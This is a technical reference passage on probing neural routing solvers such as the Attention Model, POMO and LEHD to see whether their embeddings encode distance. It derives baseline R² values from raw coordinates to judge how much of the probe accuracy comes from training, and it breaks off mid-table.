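# Probing neural routing solvers for distance and geometry, and what probe accuracy shows about use

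## Routing solvers, their embeddings, and probes

Solving a routing problem means finding the shortest way to visit a set of places. Delivery firms and factories face these problems every day, and operations researchers have spent several decades building strong programs to solve them. Concorde finds provably shortest tours, and the heuristic LKH3 usually finds tours of the same length but doesn't prove that they are the shortest. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also trained neural networks to solve routing problems. These networks learn from many random problems and then build a good route for a new one in a fraction of a second.

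The network represents each stop as a vector of numbers, called its embedding. Training sets those numbers, and no engineer decides what they should mean. Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, describe this opacity as a practical barrier to industrial use, because when a learned solver returns a poor tour, its operators cannot tell whether the input was unfamiliar or the network misapplied a sound rule.

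Probing is one of the simpler ways to examine a neural routing solver. A researcher takes the embeddings from a finished network and trains a small separate predictor, the probe, to recover a chosen property from them, such as the distance between two stops. If the probe succeeds, the embeddings contain the property in a form the probe can extract. Showing that the solver uses that property to choose its routes requires a different kind of evidence.

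### The two problems

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest closed tour that visits every node in a given set once. Most neural solvers handle the version in which the nodes are points in the plane and the length of each leg is the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance between its two nodes. Twenty nodes already allow 19!/2 different tours, about 6 × 10¹⁶ (this reference's own calculation).

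The capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP) adds a depot, a demand for each customer, and a fixed vehicle capacity. The solver must divide the customers among several routes that start and end at the depot, so that no route's total demand exceeds the capacity. The goal is again to minimize the total length.

Researchers mostly train and test routing solvers on artificial instances. In *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018) draw the TSP nodes uniformly at random from the unit square. They call this choice neither easy nor artificially hard, and it makes results comparable with earlier work. For the CVRP, they place the depot and customers the same way and draw each demand from the integers 1 to 9. The capacity is 30 for 20 customers, 40 for 50 and 50 for 100. Since the average demand is 5, an instance with 100 customers needs about ten routes or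 more (this reference's own calculation). Later work, including most of the probing work, has largely kept this setup, so the findings apply primarily to uniformly scattered points and are weaker evidence about other layouts, such as towns along a road.

### From coordinates to the next stop

The Attention Model, a solver introduced by Kool et al., is a transformer, a type of network whose layers let every element of a set draw information from all the others. For a TSP instance with 20 nodes, the elements are the 20 nodes.

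The process begins with two numbers per node, its coordinates $x_i$. A learned linear projection turns them into 128 numbers:

$$h_i^{(0)} = W x_i + b$$

This vector is the initial embedding. Each of its 128 entries is a weighted sum of the two coordinates plus a constant, so it contains no information beyond the coordinates themselves.

Next, each attention layer computes three shorter vectors from each node's embedding: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of node i's query with node j's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length, measures how compatible the two nodes are. A softmax function turns these compatibilities into positive weights that sum to one, and node i receives the weighted sum of all the values. The Attention Model runs eight such computations in parallel, each with vectors of length 16. It adds the result to the old embedding, normalises the sum, and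 passes it through a small feed-forward network that processes each node separately. After this, a node's embedding can depend on the positions of all the other nodes.

Three of these layers make up the encoder, the part of the solver that computes node embeddings from the instance. Kool and colleagues varied the number of layers on 20-node instances and measured the optimality gap, which is how much longer a solver's route is than the best known one. The gap was 10.5 per cent with no attention layers in the encoder, about 1 per cent with one layer, and about 0.3 per cent with three.

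The decoder then builds the tour, one node at a time. Suppose the route so far ends at node 3. That is the current node, and every unvisited stop is a candidate node. What remains is to find a path from node 3 through all the candidates and back to the first node, so the decoder needs no information about the order of the stops in between. It joins three vectors into a context: the embedding of the current node, the embedding of the first node, and the mean of all the node embeddings. One more round of attention condenses this context into a query $q$. Each candidate j supplies a key $k_j$, which is a linear function of its embedding, and gets the score

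$$u_j = 10 \cdot \tanh\left(\frac{q^{\top} k_j}{\sqrt{128}}\right)$$

A mask, which is a programmed rule with no learned weights, sets the score of every visited node to minus infinity. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, and the solver either takes the most probable node (greedy decoding) or samples one according to these probabilities. The chosen node becomes the current node, and the decoder repeats the process until no candidates are left.

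For the CVRP, each customer's input includes its coordinates and its demand divided by the vehicle's capacity. The context includes the remaining capacity, and the mask also rules out any customer whose demand exceeds it.

The network never receives a distance as input during this process. Tour length is used only in training, when the solver samples a tour and the REINFORCE algorithm compares its length with a reference length, called the baseline. The algorithm makes the choices that led to the tour more probable if the tour is shorter than the baseline, and less probable if it is longer. In the Attention Model, the baseline is the length of the greedy tour built by the best earlier version of the network.

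### The Attention Model, POMO and LEHD

Most of the probing evidence concerns three solvers, the oldest of which is the Attention Model. *POMO* (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020) keeps its network nearly unchanged, with six encoder layers instead of three, but trains it differently. A closed tour has no natural first node, yet the original decoder has to pick one. POMO starts a separate tour from every node, so 100 tours for 100 nodes, and uses their average length as the baseline. When Kwon and colleagues trained the same network both ways and built a single greedy tour for each 100-node instance, the optimality gap fell from 3.51 per cent with the original training to 1.07 per cent with POMO's. Their headline figure of 0.14 per cent comes from keeping the best of many tours, one from each starting node on eight rotated or mirrored copies of the instance.

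*Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes LEHD (Light Encoder and Heavy Decoder), a solver that shifts most of the attention layers from the encoder to the decoder. Its encoder has one layer and its decoder has six. At every step, the decoder keeps only the encoder's embeddings of the current node, the first node and the unvisited candidates. It multiplies the current node's embedding by one learned matrix and the first node's by another, to distinguish them from the candidates, then runs the whole set through all six layers again. A final linear map turns each candidate's resulting embedding into a score.

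This takes far more computation per step, too much for reinforcement learning in practice, so Luo and colleagues trained the network on solutions from conventional solvers. For the TSP, they took the optimal tours of one million 100-node instances and trained the network to reproduce random stretches of them node by node.

| | Attention Model | POMO | LEHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers in the encoder | 3 | 6 | 1 |
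| Attention layers in the decoder | 1, for the context only | 1, for the context only | 6, for all remaining nodes |
| Node embeddings | fixed for the whole instance | fixed for the whole instance | new at every step |
| Current node marked in the embeddings | no | no | yes |
| Training signal | tour length | tour length | tours from conventional solvers |
| Gap of one greedy tour, 100-node TSP | 4.53% | 1.07% | 0.58% |

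The gaps in the last row come from each solver's own paper. The contrast grows with instance size. Luo and his co-authors tested LEHD and POMO on 1,000-node instances, ten times as large as those in training. A single greedy tour from LEHD was 3.2 per cent too long, while POMO's best of many tours was 40.6 per cent too long. They attribute the difference to POMO's fixed embeddings, arguing that a vector computed once has to summarise a node's relations to all the others, which gets harder as the number of nodes grows. A POMO network that they trained on solved instances still did badly on large ones, so supervised training does not explain the difference.

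The third and fourth rows of the table matter most for probing. In the Attention Model and POMO, the embedding of node 7 is the same whether the route ends at node 3 or at node 12. The encoder finishes before the route begins, so the embedding cannot single out the distance from node 7 to the current node. That distance depends on two vectors, which the decoder combines only when it multiplies the query by the key. In LEHD, the embedding of node 7 changes whenever the current node changes. Six layers of attention may have encoded in it how node 7 relates to the marked current node, and the score is a weighted sum of its entries. The same probe therefore tests rather different embeddings in the two types of solver.

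### How a probe works

Alain and Bengio introduced the linear classifier probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to examine individual layers of a network. They found that the classes became easier to separate with each layer. Zhang, Cao and colleagues applied the method to the three routing solvers in *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models* (2025), and their distance probe is a good example of how researchers build a probe.

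They generate 10,000 random TSP instances of a given size and run each through a trained solver whose weights stay frozen. From every instance they take the current node i and a random candidate j, and copy out the two embeddings at the layer under study. Joined end to end, these make 256 numbers. The true distance between the two nodes is the label. Part of the data serves to fit the probe and the rest to test it. The probe itself is a linear regression,

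$$\hat{d}_{ij} = a^{\top} h_i + b^{\top} h_j + c$$

where the weights $a$ and $b$ and the constant $c$ are all that it learns. Fitting takes seconds.

For a numerical property such as distance the usual score is R², the share of the variance that the predictor explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (d - \hat{d})^2}{\sum (d - \bar{d})^2}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the mean distance. A perfect probe scores 1, one that does no better than guessing the mean scores 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on new data. Even a high R² can leave large errors. The distances in this kind of data have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so an R² of 0.75 leaves a typical error of 0.125, an eighth of the square's side, and an R² of 0.99 leaves 0.025 (this reference's own calculation). That difference matters a great deal for a solver that has to choose between two neighbours at nearly the same distance.

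Other properties are binary, such as whether the leg from i to j belongs to the optimal tour or whether two customers are on the same route. For these, the probe is a classifier, often scored by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

Scores should come from held-out instances, which were not used to fit the probe. A regression with 256 inputs of pure noise and 10,000 training pairs would still reach an R² of about 0.026 on its training data (this reference's own calculation). This spurious R² rises quickly with fewer pairs or a more flexible probe.

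A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the embeddings' entries, so its success means that the property is encoded there in a nearly explicit form. A nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network with a hidden layer, can compute more complex functions. If it predicts the distance between two nodes correctly, the embeddings may encode the distance itself, or they may encode the coordinates, from which the probe computes the distance. Zhang and colleagues use only linear probes, but they also run a second version of their distance probe, which adds the elementwise product of the two nodes' embeddings to the inputs as 128 further numbers. These products are meant to imitate the attention step, in which the Attention Model and POMO multiply the current node's information with the candidate's. This version is linear in its inputs but not in the embeddings, so it can do some computation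 beyond weighing and adding the embeddings' entries.

### Decodable, learned, used

A probe score bears on three questions, and it answers only one of them by itself.

A property is decodable if a stated kind of probe can recover it from the embeddings, and the probe's score on held-out data shows this directly. The result depends on the kind of probe, since a nonlinear probe can easily recover a distance that a linear probe cannot.

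To test whether training made a property decodable from a routing solver's embeddings, researchers can train the same probe on the raw coordinates or on the embeddings of a network with random weights. They need this comparison because the instance already contains the coordinates, and some properties follow from them so simply that almost any network would pass them on. Researchers can also give the probe a control task with arbitrary labels to see how much it can learn on its own.

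A network uses a property if changing that property inside the network changes the output in the way the property predicts. No probe score can show this, because the probe is not part of the solver, and the solver's later layers may not use the information the probe detects. Narad and his co-authors acknowledge the same limit in their study of a TSP solver's internal features. They call their analysis "primarily correlational" because it does not establish that any feature causes the choice of a node.

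For the CVRP, Zhang and his co-authors trained a probe to predict the sum of two customers' demands from their initial embeddings, before any attention layer, and it reached an R² of 1. This accuracy does not depend on training the solver. The initial embedding is a linear projection of three numbers, including demand, and demand can be recovered as a weighted sum of the embedding's components after practically any such projection to 128 dimensions, even one with random weights.

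A probe's score doesn't show whether a solver uses the information the probe recovers. Two CVRP solvers could share the same first layer, while the later layers of one use demand to save large customers for a vehicle with enough spare capacity and those of the other cancel demand out. A probe for demand on the first layer would score 1 on both. Both would also return legal routes, because the mask blocks every customer who no longer fits, whatever the network does. Zhang and his co-authors raise this possibility when they ask whether the solvers might "merely rely on masking", but a probe for demand can only establish that the information is present.

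An experiment could test whether the network uses demand or only encodes it. The encoder would receive a false demand for one customer, such as 1 instead of the true 9, while the mask keeps the true value. If the next-stop probabilities shift in the direction expected for a smaller demand, the network uses demand. If they stay the same across many instances, demand is decodable but unused.

Distance in the TSP is a harder case than demand because it is neither an input nor a weighted sum of the coordinates. When a linear probe recovers it from a deep layer, the trained network may well have contributed something. How much the network contributed depends on what the same probe could have extracted from the coordinates alone.

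## How much distance a probe can recover from coordinates alone

The distance between two nodes is a fixed function of their four coordinates, so we can work out algebraically how much of it a given probe can extract from them, without training or running a solver. The calculation below uses the standard test setting, in which two points i and j fall independently and uniformly in the unit square. We measure positions from the centre of the square, so $u = x - (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and each component of $u$ lies between −½ and ½. This shift changes no distance, and a linear probe absorbs it into its constant.

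MathWorld's *Square Line Picking* gives the mean of the distance $d = |u_i - u_j|$ as

$$E[d] = \frac{2 + \sqrt2 + 5\ln(1+\sqrt2)}{15} = 0.5214$$

The mean of $d^2$ is 1/3, so the variance is 1/3 − 0.5214² = 0.0615 and the standard deviation is 0.248. The best fit on a single feature $z$ explains the share

$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(d, z)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(z)\,\mathrm{Var}(d)}$$

of that variance, and the shares of uncorrelated features add up. All the R² values derived from these figures are this reference's own calculation.

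### A linear probe scores exactly zero

The best linear probe on the coordinates of a pair of points has an R² of exactly 0 for distance, because none of the four coordinates correlates with distance. Mirroring both points in the vertical midline of the square flips the sign of their horizontal coordinates, measured from the centre, but leaves their distance $d$ unchanged. The mirrored pair is exactly as probable as the original, so the average of $d$ times a horizontal coordinate equals its own negative and must be zero. Mirroring in the horizontal midline gives the same result for the vertical coordinates. The best linear probe therefore sets all its weights to zero and predicts the mean distance, 0.521, for every pair.

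The nonlinearity of Euclidean distance, which Zhang and colleagues give as the reason for the zero, explains it only in part. The zero also depends on the symmetry of the square, which cancels every linear trend when both points vary. If one point is fixed at a corner and only the other varies, a linear probe on the free point's coordinates reaches an R² of 0.95. The distance formula still contains squares and a square root, but over this range distance is close to a linear function of the coordinates. (The covariance with each coordinate is 0.0567 and the variance of the distance is 0.0811, so R² = 2 × 12 × 0.0567²/0.0811.)

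A linear probe that recovers the distance to a depot in a fixed corner has recovered almost nothing beyond the coordinates. The baseline of 0 also depends on the layout of the customers. If they cluster on the left of the map and thin out on the right, distance correlates with the horizontal coordinate, so a researcher who probes a solver on clustered instances has to measure the baseline instead of assuming it is 0.

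A linear probe also scores zero on a solver's initial embeddings, because a weighted sum of their entries is still a weighted sum of the coordinates. For the Attention Model's initial embeddings, Zhang and colleagues measured −0.0003 on 20-node instances and −0.0012 on 100-node instances. A probe that fits noise is expected to score slightly below zero on new pairs.

### Any sum of one term per node stays below about 0.23

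Deeper layers can compute nonlinear functions of a node's position, such as its squared distance from the centre. Suppose the prediction is $f(u_i) + g(u_j)$, where $f$ and $g$ may be any functions at all. The best choice for both is the mean distance from the given position to a random point, less a constant. This mean distance is 0.383 from the centre of the square and 0.765 from a corner. Over all positions its variance is 0.00706 by numerical integration, and the two points contribute equally, so the highest possible R² is

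$$\frac{2 \times 0.00706}{0.0615} \approx 0.23$$

Nearly all of this comes from how far each point lies from the centre. The sum $S = |u_i|^2 + |u_j|^2$ has a covariance of 0.0177 with distance and a variance of 1/45, which alone gives an R² of 0.229. Points near the edge tend to be far from other points, but a sum of separate terms cannot show whether two such points are neighbours or lie on opposite sides of the square.

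This ceiling applies to the linear probe on two concatenated embeddings because its prediction is a sum of one term per node. If each embedding depends only on its own node's position, the probe cannot exceed 0.23, however many nonlinear layers produced the embedding. It can exceed 0.23 only if one node's embedding contains information about the other node's position, which attention can supply. Zhang and colleagues report scores of 0.20 to 0.25 for the final encoder layers of the Attention Model and POMO, close to the ceiling.

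### Product terms reach about 0.71

Zhang and colleagues' second probe also receives the products of the two nodes' entries. For raw coordinates, the useful combination of these products is $u_i \cdot u_j$, the product of the horizontal coordinates plus the product of the vertical ones. It is positive when both points lie on the same side of the centre and negative when they lie on opposite sides, so it falls as distance grows.

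Its variance is 2 × (1/12)² = 1/72. The covariance takes a few more steps. Let $p$ be the horizontal gap between the points. Given $p$, their horizontal midpoint is uniform on an interval of length $1-p$ around the centre, so its mean square is $(1-p)^2/12$. The product of the two horizontal coordinates equals the squared midpoint minus $p^2/4$. Its average for a given gap is therefore

$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{12} - \frac{p^2}{4} = \frac{1 - 2p - 2p^2}{12}$$

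Multiplying by $d$, averaging, and doubling the result for the two axes gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(d,\, u_i \cdot u_j) = \frac{E[d] - 2E[dp] - E[d^3]}{6} = \frac{0.5214 - 0.4283 - 0.2407}{6} = -0.0246$$

$E[d^3]$ appears because the squared horizontal and vertical gaps add up to $d^2$. The density of $d$ listed on MathWorld gives $E[d^3]$ = 0.2407, and direct integration gives $E[dp]$ = 0.2142. R² is then 0.0246² × 72/0.0615, or about 0.71.

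The same figure holds for initial embeddings. Entry k of such an embedding is $w_k \cdot x + b_k$, so the product of two nodes' k-th entries expands into products of their coordinates plus terms already in the linear part of the probe. With 128 entries, the probe has more than enough products to isolate the combination it needs. The expansion also includes products of one node's horizontal coordinate with the other's vertical coordinate, but these don't help, because mirroring both points in one midline reverses the sign of these products without changing the distance.

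Zhang and colleagues measured 0.7111 for 20 nodes and 0.7143 for 100. These scores agree with the value expected for independent uniform points, which suggests that the pairs in their data, a current node and a random candidate, behave much like such points. They take the score as a sign that initial embeddings with products have "linear explanatory power for Euclidean distances". The embeddings do have this power, but it comes from the square and the form of the probe, so a first layer with random weights would give the same 0.71.

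### Squared coordinates bring the score to about 0.94

Products alone leave out part of the formula for squared distance:

$$d^2 = |u_i|^2 + |u_j|^2 - 2\,u_i \cdot u_j$$

A probe that also receives the squared coordinates has all the ingredients. Reflecting one of the two points through the centre reverses the sign of the product and leaves the squares unchanged, so the two features are uncorrelated and their shares add up: 0.709 + 0.229 = 0.94. The best fit is

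$$\hat d = 0.256 + 0.796\,S - 1.772\,u_i \cdot u_j$$

which is close to a multiple of squared distance plus a constant. The missing 6 per cent is the difference between a square root and the straight line that best approximates it.

A feed-forward layer in the solver can write an approximation of the square $|u_i|^2$ into the embedding of node i without using any other node. The score of a probe with product terms would then rise from 0.71 towards 0.94 even if the attention layers did nothing. It could rise further, because weighted sums of products of more elaborate functions of each position can approximate distance arbitrarily closely. Probes with products therefore have no ceiling like the 0.23 for probes without them. They can score highly even when each embedding contains only a nonlinear form of its node's own position.

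R² also drops when a quantity puts distances in the right order but on a different scale. Squared distance, fitted with one weight and a constant, has an R² of 0.937, yet it ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest exactly as distance does. A solver that needed only the nearest candidate would lose nothing by computing $d^2$ instead of $d$. A fit can also have a high R² and still get short distances wrong. In a 100-node instance the nearest neighbour is typically about 0.05 away, but the best fit above never predicts a distance below 0.166 for any pair in the square (this reference's own calculation).

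### One pair by hand

Suppose node i is at (0.1, 0.2) and node j is at (0.1, 0.4), near the left edge of the square. Measured from the centre, they are at (−0.4, −0.3) and (−0.4, −0.1). Their squared lengths are 0.25 and 0.17, which add up to $S$ = 0.42. The product term is 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.19. The squared distance is therefore 0.42 − 2 × 0.19 = 0.04, and the distance is 0.2, which matches the difference between their y-coordinates.

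The linear probe predicts 0.521, as it does for every pair. The best fit on the squares alone gives 0.256 + 0.796 × 0.42 = 0.590. This is worse because both points lie far from the centre, and such points are usually far apart. The product probe gives 0.521 − 1.772 × 0.19 = 0.185, a good estimate. A probe with both features predicts 0.254.

Each predictor fails on some pairs. Reflecting j through the centre to (0.9, 0.6) does not change either point's distance from the centre, so the probe on squares still predicts 0.590, although the distance between the points is now 0.894. When i is at the centre, the product term is zero, so the product probe predicts the mean wherever j is.

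| Prediction (this reference's own calculation) | (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 0.200 | 0.894 | 0.100 |
| Coordinates only | 0.521 | 0.521 | 0.521 |
| Squares only | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.264 |
| Products only | 0.185 | 0.858 | 0.521 |
| Products and squares | 0.254 | 0.927 | 0.264 |

### The structural probe

Regression on concatenated vectors can use any weighted sum that predicts distance. It can predict negative distances, and because it fits separate weights for the two nodes, it can predict a different distance from i to j than from j to i. A stricter probe from language research tests whether distances between the embeddings match the target.

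Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, devised it for sentences. Their target was the distance between two words in the parse tree, the diagram of which word depends on which, counted as the number of edges on the path between them. The probe consists of a single matrix $B$ and predicts

$$\hat d_{ij} = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 = (h_i - h_j)^\top A\,(h_i - h_j), \qquad A = B^\top B$$

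They fitted a single $B$ for all sentences by gradient descent, minimising the absolute difference between the predicted and true distances over all pairs of words in each sentence. The predicted distances are automatically symmetric and never negative, and they depend only on the difference between the two vectors. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out this restriction, noting that such distances are not designed to also carry the direction and type of a grammatical relation.

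A good fit supports the claim that one linear map, the same for all inputs, makes the distances between vectors match the target distances. Hewitt and Manning call this a global property of the space, because the probe must recover every word's distance to every other word, not just link each word to its immediate neighbour in the tree. They also limited the number of rows in $B$ to test how many dimensions the structure needs. For vectors of up to 1,024 entries, using more than 64 or 128 rows brought no further gain. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses this protocol, fitting such a matrix with 64 rows to each layer of a language model.

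Their baselines show why the result was informative for language. They built a tree for each sentence from the predicted distances and counted the edges that agreed with the human parse. For one layer of the language model BERT-large, 82.5 per cent of the edges agreed. Chaining the words from left to right got 48.9 per cent, and a network layer with random weights on top of context-free word vectors got 59.8 per cent. The input doesn't include the tree distances between words, and the large gap between the trained network and the baselines is evidence that the network learned some of this structure in training.

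For points in the plane, the baseline is perfect because distances between the coordinates are the target distances, so $B$ can be the identity matrix. Initial embeddings do equally well because the difference between two of them is $W(x_i - x_j)$, and a matrix $B$ that inverts $W$ on its two-dimensional range returns the original difference. The structural probe therefore scores an R² of 1 on a routing solver before the first attention layer, with trained or random weights (this reference's own calculation). Later layers can preserve or distort this geometry but cannot improve on it.

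That perfect score requires the same power on both sides, either plain length for plain distance or squared length for squared distance. Hewitt and Manning compared squared length with plain tree distance because it worked better in practice. Squared length suits a tree because, if every edge has its own perpendicular axis, two words n edges apart are separated by n perpendicular unit steps, and by Pythagoras their squared distance is n. This argument doesn't apply to straight-line distance in the plane. Fitting $\lVert B(x_i - x_j)\rVert^2$ to plain $d$ by least squares gives 1.27 $d^2$ and an R² of only 0.57, or 0.94 if the probe also has a free constant (this reference's own calculation). A researcher who copied the formula unchanged could mistake the lower R² for a defect of the solver.

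A probe's score also depends on which pairs of nodes it is trained and tested on. Suppose a solver like LEHD, which recomputes its embeddings at every step, keeps each candidate's distance to the current node in one entry of that candidate's embedding. Two candidates on opposite sides of the current node, each 0.2 away, would both have 0.2 in that entry although they are 0.4 apart. A concatenation probe trained and tested only on pairs of the current node and a candidate would score 1, and so would a structural probe if the current node's own entry is zero. Only training and testing on pairs of candidates as well would show that the entry lacks the distances between them. Zhang and colleagues' pairs always include the current node, so they can test what information the solver has available for its next choice but cannot establish a global geometry.

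### Four probe forms and what each can express

The fourth common form of probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with a hidden layer. With enough hidden units, it can approximate any continuous function of its inputs, and the distance between two points is a continuous function of their four coordinates. Its R² on raw coordinates therefore approaches 1 given enough training pairs.

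| Probe | Prediction | What it can express | R² from coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | $a^\top h_i + b^\top h_j + c$ | a sum of one linear term per node | 0 |
| Concatenation with products | the same, plus $\sum_k w_k h_{ik} h_{jk}$ | also the agreement of the two nodes in each entry | 0.71 |
| Structural, with matching powers | $\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert$ | the length of the difference vector after a linear map | 1 |
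| Multilayer perceptron | a trained nonlinear function of $h_i$ and $h_j$ | any continuous relation, with enough hidden units | approaches 1 |

The number of weights in a probe is a poor guide to what it can express. For embeddings of 128 entries, the concatenation probe has 257 weights, the version with products has 385, and the structural probe with a full square $B$ has 16,384 (this reference's own calculation). Yet the concatenation probe recovers the sum of two customers' demands perfectly, while the structural probe cannot express it, because it uses only the difference between the two embeddings, which doesn't determine their sum.

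Researchers disagree about whether probes should be linear. Davies and Khakzar (2024) review the arguments in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. Some favor linear probes because a network's final layer has to make its classes linearly separable, so a linear probe matches what the output step can use. A very flexible probe can also learn the task itself, so its score reflects the probe more than the embeddings. Others favor nonlinear probes because networks are nonlinear throughout and may well encode properties nonlinearly, especially in the middle layers, and some researchers want the probe to mirror the architecture it examines. The review uses "structural probing" in a wider sense, for training any such predictor.

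The architecture of the Attention Model and POMO supports using product terms in the probe, but these terms only partly match what the decoder can compute. The decoder's learned matrices let it multiply any entry of the current node's embedding with any entry of the candidate's, while the probe multiplies only entries in the same position. The probe could therefore miss a relation that the decoder computes easily. An MLP would detect such a relation, but it would also recover the distance from the bare coordinates.

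Hewitt and Manning chose a narrow probe because it tests one exact hypothesis about the vectors, though they grant that a deep probe would almost certainly parse more accurately. In a companion post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt calls the question any probe is used to answer a proxy for what the network has learned.

In routing, most of these probes can already extract distance from the input. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) says Zhang and colleagues showed that distances are "linearly decodable" from the solvers' internal representations. That phrase covers probes with and without product terms, and the same score means very different things for the two. An R² of 0.75 from a concatenation probe would be far above what the probe could achieve using coordinates or other functions of each node's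 own position. From a probe with product terms, it would be 0.04 above the score from raw coordinates. From a structural probe with matching powers, it would mean that a quarter of the variance the probe can explain from the coordinates could no longer be recovered from the solver's representations.

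## Distance probes on trained solvers

Zhang and colleagues describe their NeurIPS 2025 study as the first systematic attempt to probe neural routing solvers. They ran their distance probe on the Attention Model, POMO and LEHD using instances of 20, 100 and 200 nodes. For each size, they took one pair of a current node and a candidate node from each of 10,000 instances. For 20 and 100 nodes, they used solvers trained on instances of the same size. For 200 nodes, they used the solvers trained on 100 nodes, to test how well the embeddings generalize to larger instances.

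They extracted the embeddings right after the first linear projection and again after the attention layers, including LEHD's decoder layers. At each point they fitted the probe with and without product terms. Over ten repeats, the standard error of the main R² scores stayed below 0.0005. That figure covers only the fitting of the probe, and retraining the solver might shift the scores by more.

### Final-layer scores and the coordinate baselines

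| R² for distance | 20 nodes, no products | 20 nodes, with products | 100 nodes, no products | 100 nodes, with products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Model, before attention | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Attention Model, last encoder layer | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| POMO, last encoder layer | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| LEHD, last decoder layer | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Coordinates alone (this reference's own calculation) | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

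Zhang and colleagues compare probe scores on each solver's last layer with those on its initial embeddings. The scores rise in every column, so they conclude that all three solvers have learned to represent distance linearly. The coordinate baselines support that conclusion for LEHD, but much less clearly for the other two solvers.

Without product terms, the Attention Model and POMO score between 0.20 and 0.25. A probe can score up to 0.23 on two embeddings that each encode only their own node's distance from the centre of the square. The maximum is slightly lower on held-out pairs, because a probe with 256 inputs fits some noise. If four fifths of the pairs were used for fitting, it would fall by about 0.025, to about 0.205 (this reference's own calculation). POMO's 0.20 at both sizes and the Attention Model's 0.22 at 100 nodes are about what a probe would score on two such embeddings.

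The Attention Model's scores on 20-node instances are above the ceiling, at 0.29 after the first attention layer and 0.25 after the third. Some information about the other node must have reached the embeddings, though it may be very little. The other node is one of only 19, so any average that attention takes over the instance contains a trace of it. If each embedding held its node's position and average distance to all the others, the ceiling would rise to 0.29 for 20 nodes and 0.24 for 100 (this reference's own calculation). The measured scores after the first layer are close to these values, at 0.290 and 0.233. This doesn't prove that the embeddings hold that average, but an average over the whole instance would be enough to produce scores this far above the original ceiling.

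Probes with product terms need a different baseline, because plain coordinates already give 0.71. POMO's 0.79 on 20 nodes is 0.08 higher. The Attention Model's 0.93 is close to the 0.94 that coordinates reach when the probe also receives their squares, and matching its 0.97 on 100 nodes takes somewhat more elaborate functions of position. Embeddings that each describe only their own node's position could still produce even that score. Zhang and colleagues did not report scores for an encoder with random weights, which would show how much of these scores comes from training.

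The training method seems to matter little for these scores. Zhang and colleagues also probed a version of POMO trained on solved instances. With product terms, probes on 20-node instances scored 0.82 for this version and 0.79 for the version trained by reinforcement learning. On 100-node instances, they scored 0.90 for both.

They then gave the probe more of what the decoder receives. For the Attention Model, they added either the mean of all node embeddings, which is part of the decoder's context, or the vector that the decoder computes from that context by attention. On 20 nodes without product terms, R² fell from 0.253 to 0.238 with the first addition and to 0.242 with the second. Both vectors are the same for every candidate at a given step, so a probe that only adds them to its sum cannot use them to tell a near candidate from a far one. By this reference's own calculation, which again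 assumes that four fifths of the pairs were used for fitting, adding 128 uninformative inputs would lower R² on held-out pairs by about 0.012, roughly the drop they measured.

### Why LEHD scores so high

A probe on LEHD reaches 0.94 without product terms, four times the maximum for embeddings that encode only their own node's position. LEHD's decoder puts information about both nodes into the candidate's embedding before the embedding reaches the probe.

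The decoder marks the current node, so each candidate can attend to it in the first decoder layer and add the result to its own embedding, which then contains the positions of both nodes. The layer's feed-forward part, which has 512 hidden units in the version Luo and colleagues trained, can compute a nonlinear function of the two positions, such as the distance between them. The probe then only has to find the direction in the candidate's embedding along which that distance varies.

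After this first decoder layer, the probe without product terms scores 0.9994 on 20-node instances, with a typical error of 0.006. Adding the products makes no notable difference here or in the last layer, where the probe scores 0.9415 with them and 0.9418 without, because the decoder has already combined the two nodes.

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways on 20-node instances. First, they probed the embeddings just before the decoder's attention layers, and R² dropped from 0.94 to 0.26, about the level of the Attention Model and POMO, so the decoder's attention must account for the difference. Then they probed the last layer using pairs of candidates instead of the current node and a candidate, and R² fell to 0.09.

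| LEHD embeddings, 20 nodes | Pair | R² for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decoder's attention | current node and candidate | 0.26 |
| After decoder layer 1 | current node and candidate | 0.9994 |
| After decoder layer 1 | two candidates | 0.26 |
| After decoder layer 6 | current node and candidate | 0.94 |
| After decoder layer 6 | two candidates | 0.09 |

LEHD's embeddings therefore resemble a list of distances from the current node more than a map of the instance. By the sixth layer, the probe can no longer recover much even of each candidate's distance from the centre, which alone would give a score of about 0.2. These scores appear to come from the probe without product terms, so the last layer might still encode the candidates' positions in a form that only a probe with product terms or a nonlinear probe could recover.

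This loss may not hurt the solver's performance on its own task. LEHD computes new embeddings at every step, so its last layer need not keep the distances between candidates. The Attention Model and POMO use fixed embeddings, which must keep enough about each node's position for the decoder to relate it to any other node later. This design would be expected to give a low probe score without product terms, so such a score is not evidence that these solvers represent distance less well than LEHD.

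### Changes with depth and during training

In all three solvers, distance is easiest to decode after the first attention layer and gets harder to decode in later layers. In contrast, AUC rises with depth for a classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained to tell an edge of the optimal tour from the edge a greedy rule would choose. The scores for 100-node instances, with product terms, show both trends.

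| 100 nodes, with products | Distance R², first layer | Distance R², last layer | Optimal-edge AUC, first layer | Optimal-edge AUC, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
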